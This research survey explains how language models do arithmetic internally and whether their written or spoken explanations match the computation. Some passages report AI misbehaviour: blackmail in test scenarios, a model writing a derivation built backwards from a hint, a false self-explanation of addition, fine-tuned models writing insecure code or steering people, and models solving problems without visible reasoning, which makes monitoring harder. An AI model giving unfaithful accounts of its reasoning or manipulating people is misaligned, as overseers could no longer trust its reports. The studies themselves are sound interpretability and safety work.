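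It is also unclear whether the models avoid blackmail by applying the principles they read about. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the stories may change what kind of character a model expects an AI to be, in which case the model would not need to consult a principle. One model trained on the advice conversations wrote out five options and rejected blackmail as contrary to its values, but the researchers did not test whether that reasoning determined its choice. Written reasoning may also become a less complete record of how models reach their answers as they improve, since Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

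## Small language models taught arithmetic by written steps

Arithmetic makes it easier to check whether a language model follows the steps in its training text, because each step has a definite result to look for. In two lines of research, researchers trained small models on worked solutions in which computer programs had generated every step, then examined what happened inside the networks.

In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) used GASING, an Indonesian way of teaching mathematics that the physicist Yohanes Surya introduced. GASING teaches addition from left to right, starting with the highest place value, whereas the usual written method starts with the units.

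### Adding from the left

To add 478 and 356 by this method:

1. Add the hundreds: 4 + 3 = 7. The result so far is 7.
2. Add the tens: 7 + 5 = 12. Add the 1 to the 7 and write the 2 after it. The result so far is 82.
3. Add the units: 8 + 6 = 14. Add the 1 to the 2 and write the 4 after it. The answer is 834.

Sometimes a carry changes more than one earlier digit. Adding 478 + 326 from the left gives 79 after the hundreds and tens. The units then add up to 14, and the carried 1 turns the 9 into 10. This carries another 1 to the 7, so the answer is 804.

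This order suits language models because they also write from left to right. A model that has to write 834 straight away must begin with the 8, which is right only if it has already accounted for the carry from the tens. Some researchers avoid this problem by having models write answers backwards. With GASING, the model can write a provisional digit and correct it in a later step.

Lumbantobing and Situngkir wrote a program that carries out the method and turned its steps into Indonesian sentences. They then trained a model with 86 million weights, starting from random values, on 90,000 examples divided equally among addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with numbers of up to three digits. Each example contained a question, the steps and the answer, and the model was trained only to predict the next token. The examples covered less than 5% of the possible problems, and they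 tested the model on 10,000 others.

### Correct steps with wrong sums

The model learned in three phases. In the first, its loss fell steeply as it learned to produce correctly formed sentences, but it got fewer than 10% of the answers right. In the second, the loss fell more slowly while accuracy rose to about 60%. Lumbantobing and Situngkir suggest that the model had by then learned the ordinary wording, which makes up most of the text, and was learning the few tokens that carry critical information. In the third phase, progress slowed again and accuracy ended above 80%. The model mastered addition and subtraction first, then improved at multiplication, and later at division.

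Before accuracy rose, the model could already put the steps in the right order, but it often got the small sums within them wrong. For example, it might write 7 + 5 = 13, carry correctly, and arrive at 844 instead of 834.

Lumbantobing and Situngkir used an intervention to check that the model's steps really depended on one another. The network consists of layers, each of which updates a set of numbers for every token in the text. A mechanism called attention lets the numbers for one token draw on those for earlier tokens. The researchers blocked attention from one written step to an earlier step that it should depend on, and measured how much the loss rose. They compared this with the effect of blocking an earlier step that should not matter:

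contrast = rise in loss from blocking a relevant step − rise in loss from blocking an irrelevant step.

In 478 + 356, for example, the step that changes the hundreds digit from 7 to 8 depends on the 12 from the tens. If blocking the 12 raises the loss by 1.5 and blocking something irrelevant raises it by 0.2, the contrast is 1.3, which means the model relies more on the step the method requires than on the irrelevant one.

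The contrast was already positive before accuracy rose. This is better evidence than correct-looking text, because a model could write plausible steps without using them. It suggests that early performance broadly followed the taught method, which is one requirement for claiming drift, although it doesn't show that the model relied only on the relevant steps.

### Whether the model remembers the small sums

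Errors in the small sums became rarer during the second phase. To see what had changed, Lumbantobing and Situngkir looked at the network's internal numbers just before it wrote each digit of a result. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the correct digit from these numbers. As the network's training went on, the probe became more accurate, mainly in the last layers.

They also applied the network's output stage to the numbers in earlier layers to estimate what the model would write if processing stopped there. The model's preference for the correct digit grew too, again mainly in the last layers.

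Lumbantobing and Situngkir conclude that the model first learned the procedure and later developed an associative memory that supplies results directly. They compare this to mental arithmetic, *mencongak* in Indonesian. If they are right, the change resembles the one from counting to remembering in letter arithmetic.

The resemblance is limited, because the model came to produce single-digit sums such as 7 + 5 = 12 directly but kept writing out the steps for larger ones such as 478 + 356 = 834. GASING treats adding two digits as a single step, so there was no multi-step procedure for memory to replace. People new to letter arithmetic can get the right answer slowly by counting, whereas the model at the corresponding stage got many of its small sums wrong.

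The probes also can't show whether the model remembers that 7 and 5 make 12 or calculates it. Any model that writes the correct digit must represent it near the output by then, so one would expect the probes to do better as the model's sums improved, whichever method it used.

Memory is still a plausible explanation for the small sums. There are only 100 ways to pair two digits, and the 22,500 or so addition problems contain about 67,000 pairs, so each pair comes up hundreds of times. Each full problem appears only once in the training examples, and none of the test problems appear there, so the model can't have remembered whole answers to them.

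These results therefore give no sign that the model drifted from GASING. A more direct test would be to change one of its written steps, say from 12 to 13, and let it continue. If it then wrote 844, it would be using the steps. If it still wrote 834, it would be getting the answer another way, and the steps would no longer be a good record of its method.

### Taking the written steps away

*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) describes stepwise internalization, a method for training a model to multiply without writing any steps. The model first learns to multiply by writing out the steps, and the researchers then delete these from the training text a little at a time.

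The written solution to 12 × 34 multiplies 12 by 4 to get 48 and by 30 to get 360, then adds these to get 408. The model reads and writes every number backwards, units first, because this makes the digits easier to predict, so the steps are 8 4 + 0 6 3 and the answer is 8 0 4.

| Stage | Steps in the training text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
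| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | None | 8 0 4 |

Longer problems need many more stages, because the steps take up 46 tokens for two four-digit numbers and 246 for two nine-digit numbers. Deng and colleagues removed eight tokens per epoch, which is one pass through the training data:

tokens removed = 8 × (training steps so far ÷ training steps per epoch), rounded down.

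At this rate, the steps for nine-digit problems take about 31 epochs to disappear. At each stage, the loss depends only on the tokens that remain:

loss = −log *p*(remaining steps, answer | problem).

The loss rewards the model for getting the right answer without the deleted tokens, whether it does the same steps internally or finds another method.

The training was unstable. On seven-digit problems, accuracy briefly fell to zero, then recovered. It did not fully recover when the researchers removed 16 tokens of the written steps per epoch, or when they removed the steps from the end instead of the beginning. They suspect that the early steps are easier to internalize because the network can spread the work across all the tokens of the problem. To make each removal less abrupt, they also removed at least one extra token about 2% of the time, so the model had some practice with fewer steps.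 Even so, when two runs on nine-digit problems differed only in random seed, one model learned to multiply without written steps and the other failed.

When the training worked, accuracy was very high. The table shows accuracy for GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 117 million weights. Both numbers in each problem had the same number of digits.

| Digits in each number | Writes out the steps | Never saw the steps | Stepwise internalization |
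|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

On nine-digit problems, the model that had internalized the steps was 11 times as fast as the one that wrote them out. On 11-digit problems, the model could not do the problems after the researchers had removed all the steps, but it still got more than 70% right when they had removed only some.

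An earlier method from the same line of work trained one network to imitate the internal states of another that wrote out its steps. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) reports that GPT-2 Small reached 97% on four-digit problems this way, but only 10% on five-digit ones.

Stepwise internalization was less successful with grade-school math word problems. Mistral 7B, a larger model, solved 51% of them after internalizing the steps, compared with 38% when trained without steps and 68% when it could write them out.

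The last two columns of the multiplication table show that training on the steps helps even if the trained model doesn't write them. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* offers a theoretical explanation. For some tasks, training on written steps greatly reduces the number of examples a model needs, and the paper proves that a model can keep this advantage while the steps are gradually removed.

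We can't tell from a model's answer alone whether it still follows the steps it used to write out, just as we can't tell with the driver who no longer mutters "clutch, lever, clutch". There is at least a hint that GPT-2 Small doesn't. It has only 12 layers, far fewer than the number of steps in a written nine-digit multiplication, so it can't do all the steps one after another before it writes a digit. It must do many of them at the same time or do something else.

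### Inside a model that multiplies without steps

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, examined the inner workings of a model trained by stepwise internalization. The model was very small, with two layers and four attention heads in each. (A head is a unit that carries out attention, and each one can draw on different tokens.) After 13 epochs, it solved all 1,000 test problems in four-digit multiplication without writing any steps. The same network trained only on problems and answers got about 1% right, and a larger one with 12 layers did no better.

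One of their problems is 8331 × 5015. The written solution multiplies the whole of 8331 by one digit of 5015 at a time, and keeps a running total:

- 8331 × 5 = 41,655
- 8331 × 10 = 83,310, for a total of 124,965
- 8331 × 0 = 0, so the total stays at 124,965
- 8331 × 5000 = 41,655,000, for a total of 41,779,965

This is ordinary long multiplication, which works row by row. Bai and colleagues found signs that the trained network works column by column instead. For each place in the answer, it multiplies the pairs of digits that contribute to that place, adds the products and the carry from the previous place, and writes the last digit of the sum.

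| Place | Products of digits | Sum of products | Sum with carry | Digit written | Next carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 1 × 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Tens | 3 × 5, 1 × 1 | 16 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 3 × 5, 3 × 1, 1 × 0 | 18 | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| Thousands | 8 × 5, 3 × 1, 3 × 0, 1 × 5 | 48 | 49 | 9 | 4 |

The other four places give 7, 7, 1 and 4, which completes 41,779,965. If *a*₀ is the units digit of the first number, *a*₁ its tens digit and so on, and *b*₀, *b*₁ and so on are the digits of the second, the total for place *k* is

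*t*ₖ = (sum of *a*ᵢ × *b*ⱼ for every pair with *i* + *j* = *k*) + carry from place *k* − 1.

The network appears to divide this work between its two layers. Each head in the first layer draws on only two digits, one from each number, and stores information about the pair at some position in the text. For each digit of the answer, the heads in the second layer draw on the few positions that hold the pairs needed. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication?* compares this to a well-organized filing system.

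For the hundreds digit, the network needs three pairs: hundreds with units, tens with tens, and units with hundreds. In the example these are 3 and 5, 3 and 1, and 1 and 0. The first layer stores the first pair at the position of the second number's units digit, and the other two at the position of its hundreds digit. Heads in the second layer read from both positions, and from a position that holds the pairs for the tens digit, which the network needs for the carry.

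The network also represents digits in a way that isn't shown in any written solution. When Bai and colleagues plotted its internal numbers in three dimensions, the ten digits formed the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd on the other.

### How far the hidden steps match the taught ones

The table compares the written solution to 8331 × 5015 with what Bai and colleagues found in the network.

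| Taught step | Inside the network | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply single digits, such as 3 × 5 | The first layer brings together one digit from each number | Close |
| Join the products into a row, such as 41,655 | Pairs of digits stay separate until a column needs them | No sign of this step |
| Shift each row to its place | The second layer selects the pairs that belong to a place | Same effect by other means |
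| Add each row to a running total, such as 124,965 | The network forms a column total with its carry, such as 49 | Different |
| Write the answer from the units upwards | The network does the same | Same |

The training text specified rows and running totals, so the network's column method is a different method from the one taught. The network would be following the instruction if it were only to multiply the digits and add everything up with carries. The difference is much like that between adding from the left and adding from the right, which give the same answer but mostly different intermediate results. People also teach the column method. GASING uses it for multiplication, starting from the largest place. For 12 × 34, it adds 3 hundreds, 4 + 6 = 10 tens and 8 units to get 408.

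The evidence for columns comes from several tests. In one, Bai and colleagues replaced one digit of the problem and measured how the network's output for each digit of the answer changed. In the successful network, the digits of the problem affected the answer digits they should. In the network that had never seen the steps, some of these links were missing for the middle digits, which it never learned to get right. This helps explain why that network failed, but any correct method of multiplying would have the same links, so the test can't show whether the successful network uses rows or columns.

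Bai and colleagues trained probes to read the column total, including its carry, from the second layer, and the probes worked much better on the successful network. The thousands column in the example comes to 49, a number that never appears in the row method. However, they don't report looking for row totals such as 124,965, so the network might represent some of those as well.

A probe also shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it. The attention patterns make the column account more convincing, because they show the needed pairs coming together at the right moment. But Bai and colleagues did not change a stored pair or a column total to see whether the answer changed. They also don't trace where the network does the first step, such as turning 3 and 5 into 15. The output of a first-layer head is a weighted sum of its codes for two digits, which identifies the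 pair but is not their product.

It's harder to tell why the network uses columns. Bai and colleagues trained another copy without written steps, but with an extra loss for errors in predicting the column totals. This copy reached 99% accuracy with similar attention patterns, although one of its heads drew on all the necessary digits at once. A network can therefore learn to multiply by columns without being trained on written rows. But the extra loss trained this copy directly on column totals, so the result doesn't show that networks tend to use columns without such training.

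The layout of the problem may matter too. Bai and colleagues argue that multiplication is hard for these networks because a digit of the answer can depend on many digits far away in the text. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes this difficulty to writing the numbers in a single line. If the products of digits are laid out in a grid, each step needs only nearby values, and a network with 321 adjustable numbers can multiply.

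By contrast, *LLMs do not think step by step in implicit reasoning* reports that probes found hardly any trace of intermediate steps in models that skip the written ones, and suggests that these models may rely on experience instead of reasoning step by step. The findings may disagree because the models and tasks differ, or because of what the probes were designed to detect. For example, someone who searched the multiplication network only for the row totals it had trained on might find little, and wrongly conclude that it had no intermediate results.

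If the column account is right, the multiplication network is a better candidate for drift than the GASING model. Its taught method is known exactly, and early in training it had to write out rows and running totals. By the end, it was getting the answers another way. But the researchers caused this change by deleting the steps, whereas the children who started counting on had been free to keep counting everything. Bai and colleagues also examined only the finished network, so they can't say when the columns appeared. The network may already have been using them for the final answer while it was still writing rows. It also can't describe its method for comparison, because it trained only on digits and a few symbols.

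### Harder problems without written steps

The largest models can now solve much harder problems without writing out any reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. At OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that this ability improves as models get better at predicting text in their initial training, and with some changes to the network's design. These tests don't show whether a model's hidden steps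 resemble the ones it would have written, because they measure only which problems it can solve.

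## Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, can add 36 and 59 without writing any steps. Researchers at Anthropic asked it for the answer in one word, then asked how it had got 95. It said it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9), which is the method schools commonly teach. But when the researchers traced the calculation inside the network, they found that it had used a different method (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*).

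### Tracing the calculation

Much of a language model's processing happens in its neurons, units that each combine many inputs into a single number. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to imitate them. This network has 30 million units called features. Only a small fraction are active at once, and many respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6.

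For each prompt, the researchers traced the model's answer back to the features that contributed to it, and then to the features that contributed to those. This produced a diagram of the calculation, called an attribution graph. They removed the parts that had little influence on the answer and manually grouped features with related meanings.

The graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku itself. To test it, the researchers change features in the real model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin, and the graph showed features for Texas between the question and the answer. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento.

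Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a successful graph captures only a small part of the model's processing, and it doesn't show how the model selects which earlier tokens to draw on. A step missing from the graph may therefore still occur in the model.

### Two paths to 95

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths, which run in parallel. One estimates the size of the sum, leading from features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and then to a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit, leading from features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 to a feature for that pair of endings, and then to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

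The number ending in 5 that is nearest to the estimate of 92 is 95. Numbers with the same last digit are ten apart, so the two paths together give the right answer as long as the estimate is off by less than 5.

Lindsey and colleagues compare the features for pairs of endings to entries in a lookup table. The network needs this intermediate step because a simple neuron adds up its inputs and responds if the total is high enough. Suppose a neuron responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 recombine the same inputs, so the neuron must also respond to at least one of them. It therefore can't respond only to pairs that add up to 5 in a single step.

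The school method also relies on knowing that 6 + 9 ends in 5, which many people know by heart. But in that method the tens digit depends on the carried 1, so a person has to add the ones first. In Haiku's graph, the size estimate already puts the sum in the nineties, and no carry appears.

The researchers tested the last-digit path in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. The feature for a 6 plus a 9 is also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding a volume's number to 1959 gives its year of publication, so the model can predict the year by adding 36 to 59. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for a 9 plus a 9, the model predicted 1998 instead of 1995.

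This shows that the path affects the answer, but it doesn't rule out carrying. Adding 9 and 9 also produces a carry, so the school method would give 1998 as well. Suppressing the features for either last digit in 36 + 59 left the size path mostly intact, which is better evidence against carrying. A more direct test would replace the feature for 6 plus 9 with one for 6 plus 0 and leave the size path alone. A model that carried would lose the 1 and answer 86, while one that combined the two paths should answer 96, the number ending in 6 nearest to 92.

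### Other accounts of how models add

Researchers using different methods have found that other models split up arithmetic in similar ways. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons that produce the answers to short arithmetic problems in four open models. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough to account for most of the models' performance, and most of these neurons responded to simple patterns. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, while others may respond because 226 is even. Each makes the right answer, 158, slightly more likely.

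When the researchers switched off the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems with that pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. They call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and place it between using a general algorithm and memorizing every answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models represent the numbers themselves. They found that each number has a position along a line and on several circles, which together form a kind of helix. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. On a circle that repeats every *T* numbers, the position of *n* is

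angle = 360° × *n* / *T*.

On the circle that repeats every 10, 36 is at 216°, the same place as 6, and 59 is at 324°, the same place as 9. The angles add up to 540°, a full turn plus 180°, which is the position of 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°. These add up to 342°, the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on this circle, so a slightly inaccurate reading could give 94 or 96 instead of 95. Circles that repeat more often, such as the one that repeats every 10, can be used to tell these numbers apart.

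Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm. They showed that the models use the helix for addition, but they could not isolate the step in which a model combines the angles. The helix for the sum also had less effect on the answer in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. They acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods working together.

Llama 3.1 8B also uses addition for questions that don't mention a sum. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked it questions such as which month is six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. The researchers had reason to expect it to move around a circle of 12 months instead. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer, help to add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

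*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Goodfire's short account of its study, works through 6 + 8. On the circle that repeats every 5, 6 and 8 sit at positions 1 and 3, which add up to 4. On the circle that repeats every 10, they add up to 14, which sits at position 4. The network does these small sums in parallel, and the resulting positions together represent 14.

To check whether plain sums and months share a mechanism, Feucht and colleagues copied part of the network's internal state from one problem to another. Copying it from 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model tend to answer February. Copying it from months into plain sums made the model give the expected total, or oddly that total plus 100, more than 60% of the time. The circles don't explain everything, though, because the researchers could change the answers by moving positions on the circles alone only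 when they made the signals ten times as strong as usual.

| Study | Information about the last digit | Information about size |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Features for pairs of endings, such as 6 and 9 | Features for approximate sums, such as near 92 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Neurons for patterns such as even numbers | Neurons for ranges, such as 150 to 180 |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Circles that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 | A line and a circle that repeats every 100 |
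| Feucht and colleagues | Circles that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 | Circles that repeat every 20, 50 or 100 |

All four studies found networks that work out partial information about a sum in parallel and then combine it. None found a network that adds the ones, carries, and then adds the tens. The studies differ on whether this is one method or many, partly because they describe the networks at different levels. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 can be described as one heuristic among many, or as part of a mechanism that represents numbers on a circle. Nikankin and colleagues think the circles are only part of a more complex mechanism.

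Nikankin and colleagues point out that the models they studied can read a multi-digit number as a single token, whereas the school method depends on separating the digits. Models that read one digit at a time might add differently.

### Whether the methods ever matched

Like the driver, Haiku describes the textbook method but does something else. The driver, however, once followed her instructor's list. Haiku drifted only if, earlier in training, it added by carrying within a forward pass, and there is no evidence that it did. Lindsey and colleagues examined only the finished model.

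The closest evidence comes from Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers published copies from different points in its training. Nikankin and colleagues examined copies at intervals of 10,000 steps, from step 23,000, the earliest that was good at arithmetic, to the final one at step 143,000. In every copy, switching off 25 of the relevant heuristic neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. On average, 79% of the heuristics' contribution came from neurons that still did the same job in the final copy. They conclude that the heuristics developed gradually and did not replace another mechanism.

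This is evidence against drift in Pythia, at least once it could add well. It is weaker evidence about Haiku, a different model trained by Anthropic. An earlier, less capable version of Pythia might have used another method, but there is no sign that the method was carrying.

Further training on a task can also strengthen a method the model already has. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on questions about months. Its accuracy on a set of questions that included much longer intervals rose from 36.3% to 71.9%. The circles suited to ordinary decimal addition became sharper, while others changed little.

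Fine-tuning changed something important besides the circles. When the researchers copied only the sharper circles into the original model, its accuracy barely rose, to 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models' internal states differed most recovered most of the improvement. The sharper circles look like practice making an existing method more precise, but fine-tuning may also have partly changed the method.

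On present evidence, Haiku is not a case of drift. It's also hard to say what method it was taught, because its training text presumably included descriptions of carrying, descriptions of other methods, and many sums with no method at all. By contrast, the small multiplication network that Bai and colleagues studied had to write out the taught rows before the researchers removed them.

### Why the explanation and the calculation can come apart

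Ordinary training on text shapes a model's explanation and its calculation separately, much as the invented programs had one loss for their code and another for their answers. Neither loss rises when the explanation fails to match the calculation inside the network. Lindsey and colleagues similarly say that a model learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through whatever changes to its weights improve its predictions.

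Language models also practise addition on text that doesn't explain a method. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" gives the example of a table of astronomical measurements, which lists periods that last 38 or 39 minutes. One period starts at minute 6, and the model predicts that it ends at minute 45, using its feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. Training a model to predict such a table teaches it to produce the total immediately, without writing down a carry.

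When Haiku writes its explanation, attention could give it some access to the internal numbers from its earlier calculation. But the explanations in its training text mostly come from people, many of whom learned to carry at school. Saying that it looked for a number near 92 ending in 5 would describe Haiku's calculation better, but would usually be a worse prediction of what a person would write. Ordinary training therefore does little to teach a model to use this access, although developers can train one specifically to describe its own behaviour.

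### What a fair explanation would include

One objection is that "how did you get that?" can be a request for a justification. A pupil who guesses 95 correctly might answer by showing that the sum works, much as golfers asked about a typical putt may have given advice. Carrying is a good justification because anyone can check it. But Haiku's reply was in the first person and the past tense, so a user would read it as a description of how it had added the numbers. The published exchange is also only one example, so researchers could ask about many sums and offer the model a choice between carrying and combining an estimate with a last digit.

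In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a faithful explanation need not mention every internal computation, but should identify the important causes and correctly describe how they led to the answer. For addition, this means a model should get the main steps right, but need not describe its internal features, just as people can't describe their neurons. People can sometimes meet this standard. When Rickard asked people whether they had calculated or remembered an answer, their reports broadly fitted their response times. People also get it wrong, like the children who said they had counted from one after audibly starting from the larger number.

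Barez and colleagues count Haiku's reply as incomplete because it leaves out the lookup features, and describe this kind of explanation as "lossy, not false". That seems too generous here. The reply is right that the ones digits matter, but it also includes a carried 1 that doesn't appear in the graph and, if the graph is accurate, wasn't part of the computation.

Haiku gave its answer before it wrote anything about carrying, so those words can't have helped to produce it. A model that writes 6 + 9 = 15, carries the 1 and then adds the tens before answering may actually be carrying, and using its lookup features only for the small sums. The GASING model, for instance, relied on its written steps. Haiku's description would be accurate for a calculation like that.

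Written steps don't always show how a model reached its answer, though. Barez and colleagues cite another case from the Anthropic study, in which the prompt for a trigonometry problem included a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that seemed to lead to 4, but the researchers found that it had worked backwards from the hint.

### Carrying in longer sums

Short sums can't show whether a model has a general method. In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) distinguishes memorising from knowing by what happens as problems get larger. A table of every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 needs 10,000 entries. Adding a digit to both numbers makes the table 100 times as long, while a rule for carrying stays the same length.

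A model that writes its answer from the left, without written corrections like GASING's, has to work out each carry before writing the digit it affects. In 147 + 255, the first digit of the answer is 3 without a carry and 4 with one. The middle digits add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if the last digits do. The last digits add up to 12, so the first digit is 4 and the answer is 402.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose in *The Lookahead Limitation* that models look only one digit ahead for a carry. Such a model would have to guess the first digit whenever the next pair adds up to 9. The researchers calculate that it would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, but they treat all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally common. With random digits, a sum of 9 comes up a tenth of the time, so guessing half of those correctly would give 95%. Two small models that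 write one digit at a time, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, scored 94.6% and 97.1%. A more targeted test gives stronger support, since both models had the most trouble with the first digit when the middle digits added up to 9.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, found evidence of a more graded process in Qwen3-4B, which they gave sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates the amount coming from the columns to the right, and then rounds it down to a whole carry:

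amount = next column's sum / 10 + following column's sum / 100 + …

For the first digit of 147 + 255, the amount is 9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02, so the carry is 1, but a slight underestimate would make it 0. For 147 + 293, the amount is 13/10 + 10/100 = 1.4, so a small error would not change the carry. Like Haiku's size path, this is an estimate of magnitude, but it serves as a carry, so this model does carry in some sense.

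Larger models have made errors of the same kind. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked commercial models from 2024 and 2025 to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits each. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. In most errors, the model either lined up the numbers wrongly or made what the researchers call a close carry error, carrying when a column added up to 9 or failing to carry when it added up to 10. These two classes covered 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Most of the Claude model's errors were close carries, while the other two more often lined up the numbers wrongly.

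For close carries, Bie and colleagues tested a simple model of chance. If each has the same independent probability *p* of going wrong, the probability of getting through *n* of them is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The researchers selected problems with exactly 15 close carries, typically with about 75 digits in each number, and looked at where the first error occurred. The pattern was often close to the prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B, but several models were less likely than predicted to fail at the last close carry.

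These errors are consistent with a model estimating each carry separately and sometimes falling on the wrong side of the threshold. They are harder to link to one internal method than the results for short sums are. The prompt told the models to write just the answer, but Bie and colleagues do not say whether the models could reason in hidden text first. Someone carrying from right to left could also occasionally mistake a 9 for a 10, so we can't tell from the errors alone which way a model worked.

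When the researchers let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it usually wrote a short program to do the addition and was much more accurate. Its remaining errors came from not using the program or miscopying the result.

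## Fine-tuned models asked to describe their new behaviour

Haiku's textbook account of addition suggests that ordinary training can shape a model's behaviour and its self-description separately. If so, training that changes the behaviour might leave the description unchanged. Researchers can test this by fine-tuning a model on examples that show a new behaviour without describing it, then asking the model what it does.

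### Risky choices, insecure code and a word game

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) asked fine-tuned models to describe their new behaviour. They had trained some models to prefer gambles, such as a 50% chance of a large reward, over smaller certain rewards, and others to write code with security flaws. A third group learned a game called Make Me Say, in which the model steers the other person into saying a particular word, such as "ring", without using the word itself. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, report that the models could describe such tendencies with significant accuracy, although the training examples demonstrated them without describing them.

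*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the three tasks with open models from Google and Alibaba. The questions included "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and "Do you write secure or insecure code?" For the game, the model had to pick its secret word from a list of ten, define it, or name a film with the word in its title. The models' answers matched their training every time for risk, 82% of the time for code, and about 70% of the time for the game.

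A model can describe itself accurately without examining its own choices. Plunkett and colleagues point out that the training that made a model seek risk may also have made it describe itself as risk-seeking. Consistent with this, Bozoukov and colleagues added one fixed set of numbers to the internal state of a model that had not been fine-tuned, and it described itself about as accurately as the fine-tuned models did. A general lean towards risk could influence both a model's choices and the words it uses to describe itself.

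The effect was also specific to each task. When the researchers used the numbers for risk on questions about code, only about 20% of answers matched the behaviour of a model trained to write insecure code. When they used the numbers for code on questions about risk, the figure was about 10%. So the training doesn't seem to have switched on a general ability to report behaviour.

### When the behaviour changes back

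If a model's self-description follows its behaviour, it should change again when later training reverses that behaviour. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested this with three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned the models first on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions, which is known to make models harmful in unrelated ways, and then on correct answers to the same questions.

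On a scale from 0 to 1, the average harmfulness of the models' responses rose from 0.07 to 0.71 after the first round of training and fell to 0.43 after the second. Their ratings of their own harmfulness rose from near zero to 0.62, then fell to 0.14. The ratings changed in the right direction both times, but after the second round they fell further than the harmfulness of the responses did. This gap was mainly in the two smaller models, and the largest returned almost to its original behaviour.

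Part of this gap may come from the way Vaugrante and colleagues measured harm. They generated ten responses to each prompt and counted only the most harmful, but averaged the self-ratings. A model that was usually harmless but occasionally very harmful would get a high score for harmful behaviour even if its self-rating fairly described its usual responses.

### Weights for choosing a condo

Plunkett and colleagues wanted to know whether models could report something more detailed than a general tendency. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five respects, including size and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and +100, and the character always chose the option with the higher score:

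score = sum of (weight × value) over the five attributes.

As a shorter example, suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 60 and walkability a weight of −40. Condo A has values of 0.9 and 0.8 on these attributes, and condo B has 0.4 and 0.2. A scores 54 − 32 = 22 and B scores 24 − 8 = 16, so Macbeth chooses A.

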